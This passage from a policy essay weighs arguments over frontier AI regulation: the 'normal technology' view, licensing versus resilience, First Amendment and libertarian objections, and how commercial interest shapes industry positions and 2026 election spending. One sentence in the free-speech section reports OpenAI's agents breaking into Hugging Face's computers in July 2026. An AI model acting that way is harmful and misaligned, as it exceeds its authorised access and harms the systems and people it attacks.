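In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor set out the view of the future behind this scepticism. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their main distinction is between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while adoption lags. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned them around the production line. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

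They think the same friction protects people from loss of control. A company would not give an AI system power over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. They call loss of control "catastrophic misalignment" and consider it by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, to which astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements settled the question. They therefore want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

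But "speculative" in this sense doesn't mean "unlikely". Before the extra measurements, 2 percent was the right estimate for YR4, and it would have justified some preparation.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but rejects the conclusion about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal at all. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he answers that it isn't, because AI systems develop abilities that even their developers did not foresee. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but argues that it matters more whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

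The theory is also hard to test against events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a very weak claim" about how AI and society affect each other, and say no particular impact is at its core. On that reading, a sudden disaster would not refute it. Yet their policy advice depends on which future is likely. They acknowledge that keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but reject the idea because it would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. That choice is sensible only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough, so their advice implies an upper limit on the probability, although they decline to state one.

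### Misuse and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to Thompson, that slow adoption does not protect against misuse. A criminal can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be "at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they disagree with Thompson about the remedy.

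They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that did not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses the ordinary legislative process. Requiring a licence for each new model would do at least the first two. They also think licensing would fail. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked to a degree because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and by their estimate, models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. Keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would require ever stricter controls on research and publication, so they ask advocates of restrictions to say in advance where the controls would end.

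They propose building resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who report software flaws and using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before criminals do. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

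They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that bombard other software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. These opponents admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once knocked major shopping sites offline.

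This objection to licensing is far more about effectiveness than probability. If a licence delays criminals by only a few months, it prevents little, however likely an attack is. The argument would weaken if the best closed models' lead grew from months to years, or if defenders could do a great deal in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They describe the rumoured federal plan for voluntary testing as fairly mild.

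Like licensing, resilience needs a capable government. Congress would have to pass and fund laws, and agencies would have to work together and warn thousands of local bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor call the federal record on this "underwhelming" but still think improving ordinary policymaking is better than bypassing it. A fair comparison would consider how an agency would actually run licensing and how the government would actually fund resilience, and neither looks impressive on those terms.

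### Which rules a low estimate defeats

Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who do not see AI as a normal technology. Lorica thinks catastrophe unlikely but goes further in some respects. He says the recent incidents show why companies need to contain their own systems better, and he thinks short delays to finish safety tests are a reasonable compromise. He would also protect employees who raise concerns and hold individual decision-makers responsible.

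He is more doubtful about compulsory insurance, because there is little history to price the risk from. He is also more doubtful about banning AI companies from serving whole categories of customer. He would like testing firms to resemble Underwriters Laboratories, which tests how products fail, rather than the credit rating agencies, whose customers before the financial crisis were the banks they rated.

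The break-even test would predict Lorica's support for light rules despite a low risk estimate. At a risk of 1 percent, the hypothetical $50 billion licence fails the test, while the $1 billion disclosure rule passes if it removes at least a hundredth of that risk.

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and opposes both rules therefore needs another premise. They might think that published safety plans change nothing, object on principle to making companies publish them, or fear that a light rule leads to a heavy one, as Narayanan and Kapoor do with restrictions on models. If the disclosure rule had a 10 percent chance of leading to the licence, its expected cost would rise to $6 billion and its break-even point from 0.5 to 2 percent, even after counting the danger the licence would remove. Opposing both rules would then be consistent with an estimate of 1 percent, but the opponent would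 also have to defend the 10 percent figure.

The result gives less support to opponents whose estimate concerns extinction. When every human life was valued at the official American rate, the licence's break-even point was only about 1 in 144,000. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, is about fourteen times higher. If his true estimate is close to that limit, it justifies opposing even the licence only if he also rejects the valuation, expects the licence to cost more than about $720 billion, or doubts that it would work.

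He could also say that the licence might backfire. If it removed a tenth of such a small danger, an added risk of only 1 in 100,000 would cancel the benefit. Barnett and Belrose both give low estimates, but they also argue that slowing AI down would do little good or some harm. When estimates are this low, that argument matters more than the estimates themselves.

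## Do free-speech and libertarian objections hold whatever the risk?

Most free-speech and libertarian objections to frontier AI rules weaken as the risk grows. American judges weigh the danger when they review government restrictions on speech, and most libertarians accept that nobody may put strangers' lives at serious risk. A few objections hold at any level of risk, and others concern how the government writes a rule rather than whether it should have one.

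The free-speech objection relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Judges have ruled on encryption software, chatbots and compulsory disclosure, but not on a licensing law for frontier AI, because no such law exists. Opponents of licensing therefore argue by analogy.

### How danger counts in a free-speech case

When the government restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply a test called strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the government must show the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests".

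A higher risk estimate helps the government show a compelling interest. Few would dispute that preventing mass death is one, so lawyers in an AI case would argue mostly about whether the danger is real. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state could not prove that the games caused harm. A judge who followed that decision would want evidence behind a risk estimate. Tests showing that a model can design a dangerous virus would help the government more than a survey in which researchers said they had grown more worried.

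The government must also show that a less restrictive rule would not achieve its goal. Suppose a model can help people make a dangerous virus. A rule that developers must block instructions for making it is narrow, and a rule that models may not discuss virology is broad. The broad rule is no narrower if the probability of a pandemic doubles, but the case for it is stronger if users can easily get around the block, because then the narrow rule fails. The danger also affects how much failure is tolerable. A block that works 99 times out of 100 may be good enough to prevent credit card fraud but not to prevent a pandemic.

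### Code as speech

Some opponents argue that requiring a licence to release an AI model is requiring a licence to publish, because a model is software and software is speech. Their main precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, because Snuffle was a munition. He sued, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with him.

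The majority treated source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as expression, because cryptographers use it to convey ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also controls machines, but the majority answered that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a practical function.

They then looked at how the licence worked. Officials decided case by case whether publication was consistent with national security and foreign policy. The officials had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline once they referred a case to the President, and a rejected applicant could not appeal to a court. Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision, a licensing requirement for speech is lawful only if any delay is short and has a fixed limit, a court can review the decision quickly, and the government has to go to court and prove its case.

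The majority struck down the encryption licence because of its form, and might have upheld it if it had included firm deadlines and a right of appeal. They did not weigh how dangerous encryption was, so a greater danger would not have changed the ruling.

The ruling gives opponents of AI licensing less than they need. The judges wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." Their decision relied on people being able to read source code, and nobody can read the numbers in a trained model the same way. The dissenting judge argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it and have no interest in its ideas, and this is even more true of AI models. A researcher who publishes a paper on training methods would have a much stronger free-speech claim than a company that sells access to a model.

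The ruling is also a weak precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they decided it. But another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting the 1965 conditions than the encryption rules did, because its suspension orders would expire and a developer could demand a hearing. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model without first going to court, which would be a problem if judges treated releasing a model as speech.

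### What a chatbot writes

A rule about what a model may write is easier to attack on free-speech grounds than a rule about the model itself. The best-known ruling on AI output came in a lawsuit over the death of a Florida teenager, who killed himself after talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot, and Google. The companies argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes.

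In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". No higher court reviewed her ruling because the case ended in a settlement, which Duffy reported in January 2026 in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

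The ruling annoyed many free-speech lawyers. Goldman says in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling is clearly wrong because stringing words together is speech, though he thinks the judge could have asked who was speaking. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that Judge Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) makes the fullest case for protecting AI output. Barthold, who works for the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, bases his argument on the reader's rights, so it does not need a human speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to receive that propaganda, they also have a right to receive what a chatbot writes.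 He adds that AI companies make editorial choices, as newspaper editors do, when they select training data and set limits on their models.

His argument also applies to liability. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The law punished booksellers even if they didn't know what was in a book, so they would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read. An AI company that had to pay for every harmful answer would likewise make its models refuse more questions. A law like SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers that neglected their duties, gives companies less reason to do this.

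Barthold's argument is strong against the rules he mostly criticises, which cover opinions, advice and companionship, but much weaker against rules meant to prevent catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were breaking into computers, and stopping them would not have kept any ideas from readers. The First Amendment has never protected words that are part of a crime, such as messages between people planning a robbery.

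The hard cases lie in between, such as a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. It gives a reader information, some of which may also be in a chemistry textbook. Barthold himself thinks states have some room to regulate AI output, though not much.

Courts have given little further guidance. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had challenged on free-speech grounds. But according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

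### Rules that make companies publish

Disclosure rules force companies to speak, and the First Amendment limits that too. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three standards that a judge might apply.

| Standard | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
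| Intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | For commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

*Zauderer* review is named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements in Ohio. Most disclosure laws that receive it survive, so lawyers dispute which disclosures are "uncontroversial" enough to qualify. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required centres opposed to abortion to give clients certain information about services. It said abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic.

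The Ninth Circuit has since applied the same reasoning to scientific claims. It rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 it upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones.

For a compulsory warning, the size of the risk may therefore matter less than how widely experts agree on it. A company required to warn customers that AI could kill millions of people could object that experts dispute this, and could cite the very wide range of published risk estimates. It would lose that argument if experts came to agree that the danger was high.

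SB 53 avoids some of the free-speech problem because developers publish their own safety framework instead of repeating the state's opinion of AI. But they must still explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it forced companies to give opinions. In 2024 it also blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could require them to publish policies they already had. Several of the largest AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required it, so they would find it harder to object.

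California is so far winning the first challenge to a law that makes AI developers publish information. xAI sued to block the state's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March 2026. In an extract published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasons that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win later. In November an appeals panel also seemed sceptical of xAI's case (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). A victory for California would give only limited support to SB 53, because the sources of training data are a plainer matter of fact than the risk of a catastrophe.

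### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. American judges almost never block publication. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government had sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to disclose secret data about nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

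In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that judges should presume any advance ban on publication unconstitutional. He thought the article at issue was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, since that takes a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. But only five countries had the weapon at the time, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by sparing it some false starts.

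Warren then weighed the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that error could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war, which could not be undone. He called this the "disparity of risk" and granted the ban. He compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements, since the Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government could suppress such reports.

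The ban covered only the technical passages, and Warren saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. He also thought the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court let newspapers print in 1971. In his view, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment in the earlier case and had no specific statute to rely on.

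Warren's reasoning could justify stopping a company from publishing a dangerous AI model, but it leaves out two parts of the break-even formula, the risk estimate and the effectiveness of the ban. He compared the size of the two losses without putting a probability on nuclear war or asking how much the article would add to it. A judge who looks only at the worst outcome on each side will favour censorship whenever somebody can describe a path to disaster.

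The ban turned out to be almost completely ineffective. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that also revealed the secret. An appeals court lifted the ban, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, which makes it a doubtful precedent.

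A ban on releasing an AI model would fail in the same way if, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, freely available models are only months behind. But Warren argued that a delay can matter a great deal even if other countries eventually get the weapon.

### Nozick on risky acts

Libertarian philosophers start from individual rights instead of the US Constitution. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people have rights over their bodies and property that nobody may violate for the general good. He thought the only legitimate state was a minimal one that protects people from force, theft and fraud. It could not license software to make the economy fairer, but it could stop one person from killing another.

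This view has trouble with risk, because almost everything people do has some chance of injuring somebody else. If any chance of injury violated a person's rights, driving a car would violate them. But if risk alone never did, a man could play Russian roulette on a stranger and do nothing wrong as long as the chamber was empty. Nozick considered a cut-off, under which an act would violate someone's rights if its expected harm (probability times severity) exceeded a set amount. But this conflicts with the traditional view that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and he never settled on a cut-off.

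He did explain why a state may forbid some dangerous acts instead of making people pay for the damage. If anyone could break your arm whenever they liked, provided they paid you afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and people whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for that fear. Payment also can't compensate people who are killed.

Both points apply to AI. If building an AI system had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the developer would be doing to each person on Earth roughly what a stranger does by aiming a gun with 100 chambers and one bullet at them and pulling the trigger. At 0.01 percent, LeCun's upper limit for AI wiping out humanity, the gun would have 10,000 chambers. A libertarian might tolerate the smaller risk but not the larger one, or tolerate neither. Either way, they could object to the gamble without first adding up the benefits of AI, because the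 people at risk never agreed to it.

The comparison is imperfect because the stranger with the gun offers his victims nothing, whereas AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill some of the people it endangers. People accept the risk that driving poses to strangers because nearly everyone benefits from driving.

Nozick argued that when the state forbids an unusually dangerous person to do something that is a normal part of life, the people who gain safety must compensate him for the disadvantage. A person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive would be owed compensation, but in Nozick's view someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people would not. Training frontier AI is hard to call a normal part of life, because very few firms do it. Using AI is already normal for many people, so a rule that took existing tools away from them would be harder to defend.

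On Nozick's account, a developer has no right to impose a serious enough risk. Under threshold deontology, by contrast, the developer has the right, but it can be overridden when the consequences become terrible. A libertarian who comes to think AI is very dangerous can therefore support restrictions on developers without giving up any principle.

### Libertarians who want AI rules

Some libertarians support strict rules for AI, including limits on the largest training runs, because they expect uncontrolled AI to kill everyone. They usually complain that regulation slows down new technology, but they want this technology to slow down so that researchers have more time to solve the technical problem of controlling it. They don't expect officials to test models competently or to work out what an AI system should value, but even a clumsy agency can make development slower and more expensive.

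A very pessimistic libertarian could accept even a rule that would probably backfire. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of survival without the rule, and the rule has a 90 percent chance of reducing that to zero and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 20 percent. The overall chance of survival with the rule is 2 percent, twice as high. But if humanity had a 50 percent chance without the rule, a rule that reduced it to zero nine times out of ten could never be worthwhile, because the overall chance with the rule would be at most 10 percent.

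The calculation changes if the rule also threatens freedom. Suppose the chance of extinction is 80 percent without a worldwide halt and 60 percent with one, but if humanity survived under the halt, whoever enforced it would have a three-in-four chance of becoming a permanent dictator. The halt would then lower the chance that people end up both alive and free from 20 percent to 10 percent. A libertarian who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction should oppose this halt, even though it makes extinction less likely.

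A higher risk estimate may strengthen both the case for control and the fear of it, because more dangerous technology may need more intrusive control. Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that a future technology might let a few people devastate civilisation, and that preventing this could require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, though he did not say that such surveillance would be right overall. His critics reply that governments have killed vast numbers of their own citizens, so a global surveillance state would also be a catastrophic danger.

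Libertarians who support AI rules tend to be more pessimistic than other supporters. This may just be because libertarians dislike regulation, so only the most worried of them become supporters. It could also suggest that libertarians have noticed something other people missed.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 libertarians, 100 put the risk from AI above 50 percent and another 300 put it between 5 and 50 percent. A group of 1,000 other people is split the same way. If libertarians support rules only when they put the risk above 50 percent, and everyone else does so above 5 percent, then 100 libertarians and 400 others will support rules. All of the libertarian supporters put the risk above 50 percent, but only a quarter of the other supporters do. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's bias. The libertarian supporters show that a high risk estimate can overcome a dislike of regulation,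 but their support is not evidence that the estimate is right.

### Cato and unchecked power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted in 2026 that frontier AI needs some guardrails. It pointed to models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks and to early signs that people might lose control of AI systems. It objected that the government had set out duties for AI companies but hardly any for itself. In June, the administration had put export controls on a leading AI company with little justification. Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, had said it would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate".

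According to Cato, no statute limits this power to the riskiest uses of AI. Officials don't have to meet any threshold or publish their reasons, and the company can't appeal. A president could therefore call a model dangerous when his real objection was that it was "too woke". Cato goes too far in claiming that a company can't go to court, since Bernstein successfully challenged rules that allowed no judicial review. But his case took about four years to reach the appeal ruling, and an AI company could lose most of its customers in that time.

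A higher risk estimate doesn't answer this objection. If frontier AI is very dangerous, the power to withdraw a model matters more, but it is also easier to abuse, because people will more readily believe that a given model is a threat. Supporters of executive power could reply that an emergency may leave no time for a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders deal with this, and its other safeguards would answer most of Cato's complaints. Officials would still have to judge what counts as an "imminent catastrophic risk".

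### Which objections a higher risk would not answer

In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Murray Rothbard (1982) rejected Nozick's treatment of risk. He argued that force is justified only against someone who is attacking or directly about to attack, and that a state which may restrain people for merely risky acts could restrain almost anything. On this view, no probability of a future catastrophe would justify requiring companies to get a licence to train a model, although the state could stop an AI system that was already attacking people. Libertarian objections are rarely more absolute than this. The weakness of Rothbard's position is that the first attack might leave no one able to respond.

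Free-speech objections are rarely absolute. Hugo Black, a Supreme Court justice until 1971, took the First Amendment's phrase "no law" literally, but the Court never adopted his view. An opponent who relies on strict scrutiny has to accept a narrow rule once there is good evidence that the danger is serious and the rule would reduce it. Montana's Right to Compute Act allows restrictions on similar terms.

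Nozick left open whether rights give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror". On his view nobody has a right to impose a risk of such a catastrophe, so his followers can support restraining a dangerous developer without settling that question. They do have to settle it for rules that burden people who endanger nobody, such as a law that let the government monitor every computer. Some would accept that law only if they thought the risk was very high, and others never would.

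The objections from Cato and Bernstein's judges concern only the form of a rule. A government that thinks a catastrophe is likely can meet them with clear criteria, deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal, without giving up much safety. An opponent who still rejected the rule would need a different reason.

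## How much of the opposition is commercial interest?

Commercial interest probably explains a large part of what AI companies say about frontier AI rules, though nobody can measure exactly how much. As of June 2026, the best evidence is that OpenAI's position on rules changed greatly while its warnings about the danger did not. Election spending is weaker evidence than critics suggest, because the main network that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much in 2026 as the main network that wanted light ones.

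A company's stake in a rule proves little on its own, because every company the rule covers has one, whether the rule is good or bad. Better evidence would be a company that changes its position as its exposure to the rule changes, while its statements about risk stay the same. Exposure here means what the rule would cost the company compared with its rivals. In the break-even formula, p has not changed in such a case, so something else must have changed the company's position.

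A company that supported one rule and opposes a later one may have reasons other than money. It may think the new rule would work less well, or that foreign competitors have become more dangerous. Its statements about risk also may not reflect what its managers believe, since warnings can make a product sound powerful and reassurances can keep regulators away. Comparing positions is most useful when the rules are similar, or when companies with different businesses face the same rule.

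### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has taken a position on almost every kind of frontier AI rule.

| Date | Rule | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A federal agency that licenses the most capable models | Proposed it |
| August 2024 | SB 1047, with safety protocols, audits and liability but no licence | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead |
| March 2025 | State AI laws | Asked the White House for relief from them, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
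| May 2025 | Government approval before release | Called it "disastrous" |
| June 2026 | Federal tests before release, yearly audits and liability | Proposed them, but with no power to block a model, and asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks |

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency for AI to a Senate subcommittee. The agency would be able to withdraw licences, and it would leave alone small companies and open-source projects whose models fell below a high level of capability. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

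SB 1047 was milder than Altman's proposal, but Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. Three weeks after Kwon's letter, OpenAI released o1, the first model it rated a "medium" risk for helping people make biological and similar weapons.

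The 2026 blueprint also presents the danger as serious, listing loss of control among the risks that "could result in catastrophic outcomes" (reprinted with a commentary in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A falling risk estimate therefore cannot explain why OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and rejected much weaker rules a year later.

OpenAI's financial stake in each proposal explains its change in position better. In May 2023 no licensing bill was close to passing, so endorsing the idea cost OpenAI nothing. When it opposed SB 1047, the bill was weeks away from reaching the governor. By 2025 any delay to a release would also have cost OpenAI far more than in 2023, because its business had grown. By June 2026 three state legislatures had passed frontier AI laws. A federal law with the same requirements would have added little to OpenAI's costs, and overriding state laws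 would have protected the company from stricter ones later.

Khan's commentary shows how well the blueprint's details suited OpenAI, though she does not try to settle the company's motives. Under the blueprint, the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Methods for testing several of the named risks do not exist yet, so if Congress overrode the state laws before anyone developed them, the state rules would be gone before the federal ones could work. The blueprint's definition of safety also covers only the most severe risks and leaves out privacy, fraud and job losses, a choice Khan calls "defensible" but also "convenient".

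OpenAI's positions may have two explanations other than commercial interest. It may always have wanted the federal government, not the states, to make the rules. That accounts for its opposition to SB 1047 but not for its reversal on licensing, which would have been federal. The reversal could instead come from a fear of losing ground to China. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House warned that state laws would help Chinese competitors, and someone with that fear can reasonably oppose a rule even if they think the risk from AI is high. But the fear of China and commercial interest are both reasons to want lighter rules, so OpenAI's behaviour can't show which mattered more.

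### Meta, Google and Elon Musk

SB 1047 is a better comparison because five American companies with different businesses had something to lose from it. Meta and Google both sent Wiener letters of objection in the summer of 2024. Meta let people download its best models and run them on their own computers, and a developer cannot recall a copy once somebody has it. Meta told Wiener that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models by making the legal risk too great. That objection closely matches what Meta stood to lose. But Google kept its best models on its own servers and still opposed the bill, so the risk specific to open models cannot explain all of the industry's opposition.

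Elon Musk endorsed California's SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, although he called it a "tough call". His company, xAI, was building models large enough for the bill to cover, so it would cost him money. He had also said that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. The simplest reading is that he supported the bill because he thought the risk was high.

A less flattering reading is that Musk may have had little to lose. xAI was behind OpenAI, which he had helped to found and had just sued again, and a rule that slows everybody down can help a company that is trying to catch up. Any measure of a company's commercial exposure to a rule therefore has to include the rule's effect on its rivals.

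Anthropic criticised early drafts of SB 1047 but concluded that the final bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Three of the five companies opposed the bill, and the heads of the other two gave it some support. Those two chief executives had been among the most willing to talk about catastrophe, but so had Altman, whose company, OpenAI, opposed the bill.

A similar test came in July 2025, when the European Union asked companies to sign a voluntary code on how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to the whole code, and Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, and later sued to block California's training-data law. Someone who fears catastrophe but otherwise dislikes regulation would make xAI's choices, and so would a company that finds safety tests cheap and disclosing its data expensive.

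### The money in the 2026 elections

Most of the money that AI interests spent on the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). It announced $100 million in commitments and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Its public goal was one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

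Four people seem to have given nearly all the money raised by the main AI super PAC. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* puts the committee's total receipts up to 14 October 2026 at about $76 million. The larger figures in the press, such as $125 million, probably include pledges.

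The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million in two equal gifts to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that this was half of what the nonprofit had raised. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, so the $40 million should not be counted as campaign spending, though it may have freed other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

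The totals depend on who is counting.

| Count | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Federal filings up to 20 October, compiled by CNBC | about $34 million | about $39 million |
| Totals reported after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by Public First's own count |

The CNBC figures come from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* and the later ones from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Part of the gap is spending on state races, which federal filings don't include. For example, Leading the Future put more than $2 million into the Florida governor's race. In both counts, the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

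The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Meta put $65 million into four pro-industry super PACs and took back $25 million in July and August 2026. Counting the remaining $40 million would put opponents of strict rules ahead. But those super PACs concentrated on state politics, including fights over data centres, and not all of the money concerned frontier AI.

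The same caution applies to other large sums. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, calculate that technology interests gave at least 20 percent of the money raised by outside groups for California legislative races, but the big donors they list include Uber and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Musk gave $486 million to help Republicans, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*, but this is almost no evidence of what he thinks of AI rules.

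In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, argues that all of this spending is self-interested. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and says they are trying to dominate the debate about their own regulation. But the total includes Anthropic, and some of the donors were supporting stricter rules, so it is a fair measure of how much the industry cares about the rules but not of how much it opposes them.

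#### The campaign against Alex Bores

In the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39 percent.

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, the same month as the vote. In it, the company presented the RAISE Act as one of three state laws that Congress should build on. At the time, OpenAI's president was among the biggest funders of a campaign against one of the law's authors.

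Brockman was spending his own money, not OpenAI's, and a person can support what a law requires but object to a state passing it. But Bores was running for Congress, where he would have worked on federal law, so someone who only disliked a patchwork of state rules had less reason to spend millions to keep him out. The spending makes more sense if the donors expected him to push for stricter federal rules than they wanted, or to defend the states' right to go further.

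Another explanation is deterrence, since defeating one prominent legislator might persuade others to keep quiet. Sledge describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund in 2024 to reward candidates who supported the industry's preferred rules and punish those who opposed them. The tactic didn't work well in New York, where the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman then dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

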